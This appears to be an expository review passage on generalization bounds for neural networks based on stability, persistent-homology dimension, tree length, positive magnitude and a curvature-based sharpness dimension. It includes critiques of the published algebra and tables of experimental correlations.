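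Suppose one trains a network twice with the same random choices, but replaces J of the n training examples before the second run. One then picks a weight vector on the first trajectory, such as the one with the largest gap. Training is stable with parameter β_n if the second trajectory contains a matching weight vector whose loss on any example differs by at most J·β_n, averaged over the random choices. A small β_n means that replacing one example hardly changes the set of models that training visits.

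The proof uses the replaced examples as a small test set. The second run never saw the J original examples, so they are independent of its trajectory, and stability limits how much the swap can change the result. This gives

average worst gap ≤ 2R_J + 2J·β_n.

R_J is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses along the trajectory can match random plus and minus signs on J fresh examples. It shrinks roughly as 1/√J, so a small J makes the first term large and a large J makes the second term large. Balancing them gives a bound of the form

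average worst gap ≲ β_n^(1/3) · (1 + average of √C),

where C is a measure of the trajectory's complexity, such as its fractal dimension or the logarithm of its lifetime sum.

If β_n falls as 1/n, the bound falls as n^(−1/3), more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2). For 50,000 examples, n^(−1/3) is 0.027 and n^(−1/2) is 0.0045. Tuci and colleagues prove that β_n falls as 1/n for a version of SGD whose learning rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/k at step k, which excludes the constant learning rates used in the earlier experiments. For smooth convex problems, their general argument gives a β_n of order T²/n after T steps. With 5,000 steps and 50,000 examples, T²/n is 500, far too large to be useful. Any practical value of the bound therefore depends on measuring β_n.

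They estimated it for a vision transformer (an image classifier with 1.2 million weights) on CIFAR-100 and for GraphSAGE (a network for graph-structured data) on a version of MNIST. After initial training, they trained each network for 500 more steps on new data, repeated those steps with 50 examples replaced, and compared the two trajectories. The table gives averages over five seeds, with gaps and bounds in percentage points of classification error.

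| Network | Learning rate | Batch size | β_n × 10⁴ | Worst gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | higher | 64 | 4.72 | 10.24 | 104.43 |
| Vision transformer | higher | 128 | 5.52 | 12.84 | 105.24 |
| Vision transformer | lower | 64 | 2.16 | 7.16 | 68.47 |
| Vision transformer | lower | 128 | 2.24 | 6.36 | 68.67 |
| GraphSAGE | higher | 64 | 2.56 | 5.48 | 75.63 |
| GraphSAGE | higher | 128 | 2.64 | 5.20 | 75.79 |
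| GraphSAGE | lower | 64 | 0.64 | 4.60 | 47.79 |
| GraphSAGE | lower | 128 | 0.80 | 4.84 | 48.59 |

Most of the bounds are about ten times the actual gap. The two above 100% are vacuous, because no gap can be that large.

These numbers say nothing about whether topology tightens the bound, because no topological quantity went into them. To avoid the cost of estimating Lipschitz constants, Tuci and colleagues replaced R_J with a limit from Massart's lemma, which depends only on how many models the trajectory contains. The bound they computed is

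2√(2 log T / J) + 2J·β_n,

with T = 500. Two trajectories with the same β_n and the same number of steps get the same bound, whatever their shapes.

The vacuous bounds seem to result from an algebra mistake. The expression is smallest when J is proportional to (log T)^(1/3), but the paper's formula has (log T)^(−1/3), which makes J too small. The published bounds for the vision transformer match J = 50 at the higher learning rate and J = 125 at the lower one. For batch size 64, J = 250 would reduce the bound at the higher rate from 104% to about 68%, and J = 500 would reduce the bound at the lower rate from 68% to about 53%. J must divide the number of training examples, but 250 and 500 divide many round numbers, such as 5,000.

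A second problem has the opposite effect, making the estimate of β_n too low. By definition, β_n bounds the difference in loss on every possible example, but the published procedure averages the difference over up to 500 examples. Tuci and colleagues concede that their estimate is optimistic because they cannot check every possible example, but averaging makes it even more optimistic. If the matched models disagreed about one example in a fifth of the runs, β_n would have to be at least 0.2/50 = 0.004, seven times the largest value in the table. Even with the best J, the bound would then be about 140%.

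β_n also does not rank the networks reliably. Tuci and colleagues write that smaller values consistently go with smaller gaps. That is true when the learning rate changes, but the network with the smaller β_n has the smaller gap in only two of the four pairs that differ just in batch size.

The new bounds hold only on average over training sets and random choices, not with high probability for a single run. They also cover only measures based on Euclidean distance, which excludes the loss-based dimension that did better in most of the grid experiments. The group's *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) still has the mutual information term in its main theorem about a newer measure, and gives a version without it in the appendix.

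The stability experiments also do not explain the adversarial failures. Each run started from weights that did not depend on the new training data, whereas the starting weights in adversarial initialization do. One could measure β_n through both stages of adversarial training to see whether it is larger for the networks with low dimensions and large gaps. Tuci and colleagues instead answer Tan and colleagues in a footnote, acknowledging "some concerns" about bounds based on fractal dimension and pointing to the stronger results of the lifetime sum itself and of positive magnitude, which estimates the effective number of distinct points on a trajectory.

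## The replacement measures and how they have fared in tests

The lifetime sum and positive magnitude grew out of an objection to the PH dimension unrelated to Tan and colleagues' experiments. In *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024), Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues, including Birdal and Şimşekli, point out that real training takes a finite number of steps, and that a finite set of points has dimension zero. Their preprint appeared a month after Tan and colleagues' preprint and does not cite it.

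The PH dimension of any finite set of T points is 0. The dimension is the smallest α ≥ 0 at which the lifetime sum stays below one fixed limit for every selection of the points. When α = 0, every edge counts as 1, and a tree joining T points has T − 1 edges, so the sum for any selection is at most T − 1.

The algorithm nevertheless returns positive numbers, because it measures how fast the tree grows over a limited range of sample sizes. It returns 2 for 400 points spread over a square, although the points themselves have dimension 0. For a network, the output describes how the trajectory fills space at the scales that a few thousand points can resolve. It estimates a true dimension only if an endless training run would keep filling some set in the same way, and the earlier bounds apply only to that limiting set. The number could still be a useful predictor, but those bounds do not connect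 it to the generalization gap of a network trained for 5,000 steps.

### The length of the tree

Andreeva and colleagues therefore drop the growth rate and use the lifetime sum itself. For any α between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − γ,

worst gap ≤ 2B · √(2 log(1 + K·E_α) / N) + 2B/√N + 3B · √((I∞ + log(1/γ)) / 2N),

where K = 2(2L√N/B)^α, N is the number of training examples and I∞ is the total mutual information between the data and the trajectory. With the loss-based distance, L is 1 by definition.

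The proof covers the trajectory with balls of radius B/(L√N). A short tree cannot reach many widely separated balls, so the number of balls is at most 1 + K·E_α. The argument fails for α above 1 because adding points could lower E_α. With α = 2, for example, splitting an edge of length 1 into two halves reduces the sum from 1 to 0.5. The experiments use α = 1, so the measure is the length of the tree, E_1.

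This bound holds for finite runs, but it depends on E_1 only through a logarithm. With N = 50,000 and B = L = 1, doubling the tree's length from 10 to 20 raises the first term from 0.0382 to 0.0396. At γ = 0.05, reducing I∞ from 10 to 8.9 would cancel this increase.

For trees of that length, ignoring the shape gives a better bound. Covering a trajectory of 5,000 points takes at most 5,000 balls, however small they are, so the first two terms can be replaced with 2√(2 log 5,000 / N), or 0.037. The theorem improves on this only if the tree is shorter than about 0.15. The theorem gives little reason to expect that E_1 will rank networks correctly, so the support for E_1 has to come from experiments.

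### Positive magnitude

Magnitude is a measure of the effective number of distinct points in a set. One chooses a scale s and gives each point b a weight β(b) such that, for every point a,

Σ_b e^(−s·d(a,b)) · β(b) = 1,

where d is the distance. The magnitude is the sum of the weights.

For two points at distance d, both weights equal 1/(1 + e^(−sd)), so the magnitude is 2/(1 + e^(−sd)). With s = 1, the magnitude is 1.05 at a distance of 0.1, 1.46 at 1 and 1.99 at 5. It behaves like a count of distinct points, rising from about 1 when the two nearly coincide to about 2 when they are far apart.

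In larger sets, some weights can be negative. Take the corners and centre of a square, with each corner 0.1 from the centre. At s = 1 each corner has weight 0.34 and the centre has weight −0.23, so the magnitude is 1.13. Positive magnitude, or PMag, adds up only the positive weights, which gives 1.36. Andreeva and colleagues introduced it because their proof works with the positive weights alone. The resulting bound is

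worst gap ≤ (2/s) · log PMag + s·B²/N + the same mutual information term,

with PMag computed at scale L·s. Setting s = √N, about 224 for 50,000 examples, makes the second term shrink as 1/√N.

They also tested s = 0.01 and suggested that the bound may stay finite there because PMag approaches 1 as s shrinks. Ordinary magnitude does approach 1, but PMag does not always do so. For the square with its centre, PMag approaches 1.26, and the first term of the bound is about 46 at s = 0.01. The theorem therefore does not support using such a small scale in general.

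### Vision transformers and graph networks

Andreeva and colleagues tested three vision transformers (ViT, Swin and CaiT, with 2.7 to 8.1 million weights) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two graph networks (GraphSAGE and GatedGCN) on a version of MNIST that represents images as graphs. For each model and dataset, they started from weights that already fit the training data, then trained for 5,000 more steps with the Adam optimizer at each of 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The table gives the granulated Kendall coefficient Ψ, with PMag at s = √N.

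| Network and data | PH dimension, loss-based | E_1, loss-based | PMag, loss-based | PH dimension, Euclidean | E_1, Euclidean | PMag, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| CaiT, CIFAR-10 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| CaiT, CIFAR-100 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
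| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| GraphSAGE, MNIST | −0.27 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

(For Swin on CIFAR-100, the paper prints two values each for the Euclidean dimension, 0.34 and 0.11, and the Euclidean E_1, 0.74 and 0.46. The table uses the lower ones, which match the averages of their components.)

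E_1 beats the dimension in all eight cases with either distance. The loss-based distance gives E_1 a higher Ψ than the Euclidean distance in only four of them. Andreeva and colleagues had to project the transformers' weight vectors into fewer dimensions to fit them in memory, and they suspect this hurt the Euclidean results. On the graph networks, which needed no projection, E_1 has a slightly higher Ψ with the Euclidean distance than with the loss-based one, but a lower plain Kendall's τ (0.60 and 0.54, compared with 0.77 and 0.74).

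For the loss-based measures on the transformers, the learning-rate and batch-size coefficients that make up Ψ are:

| Network and data | Learning rate, PH dimension | Learning rate, E_1 | Batch size, PH dimension | Batch size, E_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | 0.78 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| CaiT, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.19 | 0.33 |
| CaiT, CIFAR-100 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
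| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | −0.57 | 0.58 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.47 | 0.47 |

E_1 and the PH dimension do equally well when only the learning rate varies. The whole advantage of E_1 comes from batch size, where the two measures' coefficients are almost exact opposites in five of the six cases. This would happen if, at each learning rate, E_1 ranked the six batch sizes in one order and the PH dimension ranked them in reverse. The simplest explanation is that both measures follow the batch size, in opposite directions. Their matching learning-rate coefficients likewise suggest that both rise with the learning rate. If so, a formula using only the learning rate and batch size could score as well as E_1 without requiring a stored trajectory. Andreeva and colleagues did not include such a baseline, although one had beaten the PH dimension on Tan and colleagues' classification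 tasks.

### Why E_1 may carry the learning rate

The lifetime sum is more prone to this problem than the PH dimension. Doubling every distance on a trajectory leaves the dimension unchanged but doubles the lifetime sum, E_1. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the learning rate largely determines how far the weights move at each step. In the transformer experiments, the highest learning rate was 100 times the lowest.

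With Euclidean distance, E_1 may mostly measure how far the optimizer travels. The optimizer's path joins all the points, so the shortest tree joining them cannot be longer. In a random walk through many dimensions, points k steps apart are about √k step lengths from each other. The nearest neighbours of each point are then the points just before and after it, and the shortest tree is the path. If late training resembles such a walk, E_1 is the number of steps times their average length. For plain SGD, the length of each step is the learning rate times the size of the gradient.

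Two comparisons with simpler quantities fit this account. For ViT on CIFAR-10, Andreeva and colleagues found that the variance of the gradients did about as well as E_1 and PMag. They say they aimed to show that the trajectory's topology matters, not to outperform such measures. In *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025), Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues, including Şimşekli but not Birdal, tested networks that generate images by gradually removing noise. E_1 and PMag correlated well with the gap on photographs of butterflies and flowers. On MNIST, PMag still did well but the results for E_1 were mixed, possibly because some networks had not converged. The team also observed that E_1 behaved very much like a measure based on the size of the gradients.

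The way Andreeva and colleagues measured the gap may further strengthen the effect of the learning rate. They subtracted the worst test accuracy during the 5,000 steps from the final training accuracy. If a high learning rate temporarily lowered training accuracy from 100% to 90% and test accuracy from 80% to 70%, and both then recovered, the gap would be 20 points throughout, but this method would give 30. The same disturbance would also lengthen the tree. When they used the final gap for ViT on CIFAR-10, E_1 and PMag still beat the dimension, but the dimension's Ψ rose to 0.36.

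The loss-based dimension's performance also depends on the optimizer. When they trained the same network with SGD, it had high coefficients for both learning rate and batch size, in line with the 2023 results. Its failure on transformers may therefore be partly due to Adam.

Andreeva and colleagues did not apply Tan and colleagues' three tests (partial correlation, adversarial initialization and changes in width) to the new measures. E_1 could do especially poorly under adversarial initialization. If the resulting networks fit the training data so closely that they barely move, E_1 would be low even though the generalization gap is large.

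### A dimension computed from curvature

In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Tuci and colleagues, again including Birdal and Şimşekli, stopped using trajectories. They started instead from how step size affects gradient descent. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature a in some direction, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so the weights overshoot but converge. A curvature of 21 gives −1.1, so each overshoot is larger than the last. The threshold is a curvature of 2/η, which is 20 in this example. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2021 that the largest curvature often stays near this threshold, or exceeds it, while the training loss keeps falling, a regime called the edge of stability.

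Nearby weight vectors then move apart in some directions and together in others. Instead of reaching a single point, the optimizer can keep wandering over a bounded set, called an attractor, which may be a fractal. The sharpness dimension estimates the attractor's dimension from the balance between stretching and shrinking. Let λ_k be the average logarithm of the stretching factor in the k-th direction, from largest to smallest, and let j be the largest number of directions for which λ_1 + … + λ_j is at least zero. Then

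sharpness dimension = j + (λ_1 + … + λ_j) / |λ_(j+1)|.

For a model with three weights, η = 0.1 and curvatures of 22, 1 and 4, the stretching factors are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, and their logarithms are 0.18, −0.11 and −0.51. The first two logarithms add to 0.08, and adding the third makes the sum negative, so j = 2 and the dimension is 2 + 0.08/0.51, or about 2.15.

A flat direction has a stretching factor of 1 and a logarithm of 0, so it can add a whole unit to the dimension. Tuci and colleagues found that a large share of directions in the 2019 language model GPT-2 are nearly flat, so the sharpness dimension of a large network could be very large. In their main bound, with 60,000 training examples, B = 1 and a covering radius of 0.01, the term containing the dimension exceeds 1 once the dimension passes about 800. The bound still includes the mutual information term, which alone exceeds 1 once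 I∞ passes about 245.

Computing the measure requires only one weight vector near convergence, along with the curvature in every direction at that point. For GPT-2's 124 million weights, the full matrix of second derivatives would take about 60 petabytes of memory, so Tuci and colleagues estimated the distribution of curvatures from random probes.

### The 2026 comparisons

Tuci and colleagues first compared their new measure with the older ones on two fully connected networks, each trained on MNIST using SGD with a 5×5 grid of learning rates and batch sizes. One was a 3-layer network with 12,960 weights, small enough for an exact calculation. Both versions of the PH dimension failed to track its generalization gap. Both versions of E_1 had only a weak positive correlation with the gap, and the sharpness dimension had the strongest correlation. Tuci and colleagues conclude that measures based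 on trajectories may fail at the edge of stability.

Their next experiment weakens that conclusion. On a 5-layer network with 278,800 weights, a PH dimension computed from the last 5,000 training steps had the best average granulated coefficient, with the sharpness dimension close behind. E_1, computed from 5,000 extra steps after training, did about as well. The sharpness dimension led only on τ, which training settings can distort more easily. Because the PH dimension failed on one MNIST network and came first on another, it is hard to rely on.

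Tuci and colleagues also trained GPT-2 from scratch on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with three optimizers. The PH dimension and E_1 were useful in some settings, but the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations. They reported three numerical estimates of the sharpness dimension and singled out two as the most consistent, which gave it more chances to show a consistent correlation. The differences were clearest for AdamW, a variant of Adam. However, the calculation uses the stretching factors of plain gradient descent, and they list extending the theory to adaptive optimizers such as Adam as future work. They did not compare any of the measures with a formula based on the training settings or run Tan and colleagues' three tests.

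Tuci and colleagues also studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later, often suddenly. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo 97 on 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs, and computed each measure at 100 points during training. E_1 correlated stably with the gap across runs with different settings, and the sharpness dimension did about as well or better.

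This is the best evidence that E_1 does not merely reflect the learning rate, because each correlation comes from a single run with fixed settings. But each correlation compares stages of one run rather than finished networks, and any quantity that falls steadily during training will correlate with a falling gap. E_1 did fall steadily in one run of a 3-layer network. In the same run, the sharpness dimension marked the sudden change better than E_1 did, dropping sharply when the network began to generalize. But it moved in the wrong direction before the change, rising while test accuracy slowly improved, and it rose again after test accuracy had reached 100% and there was no gap left to predict.
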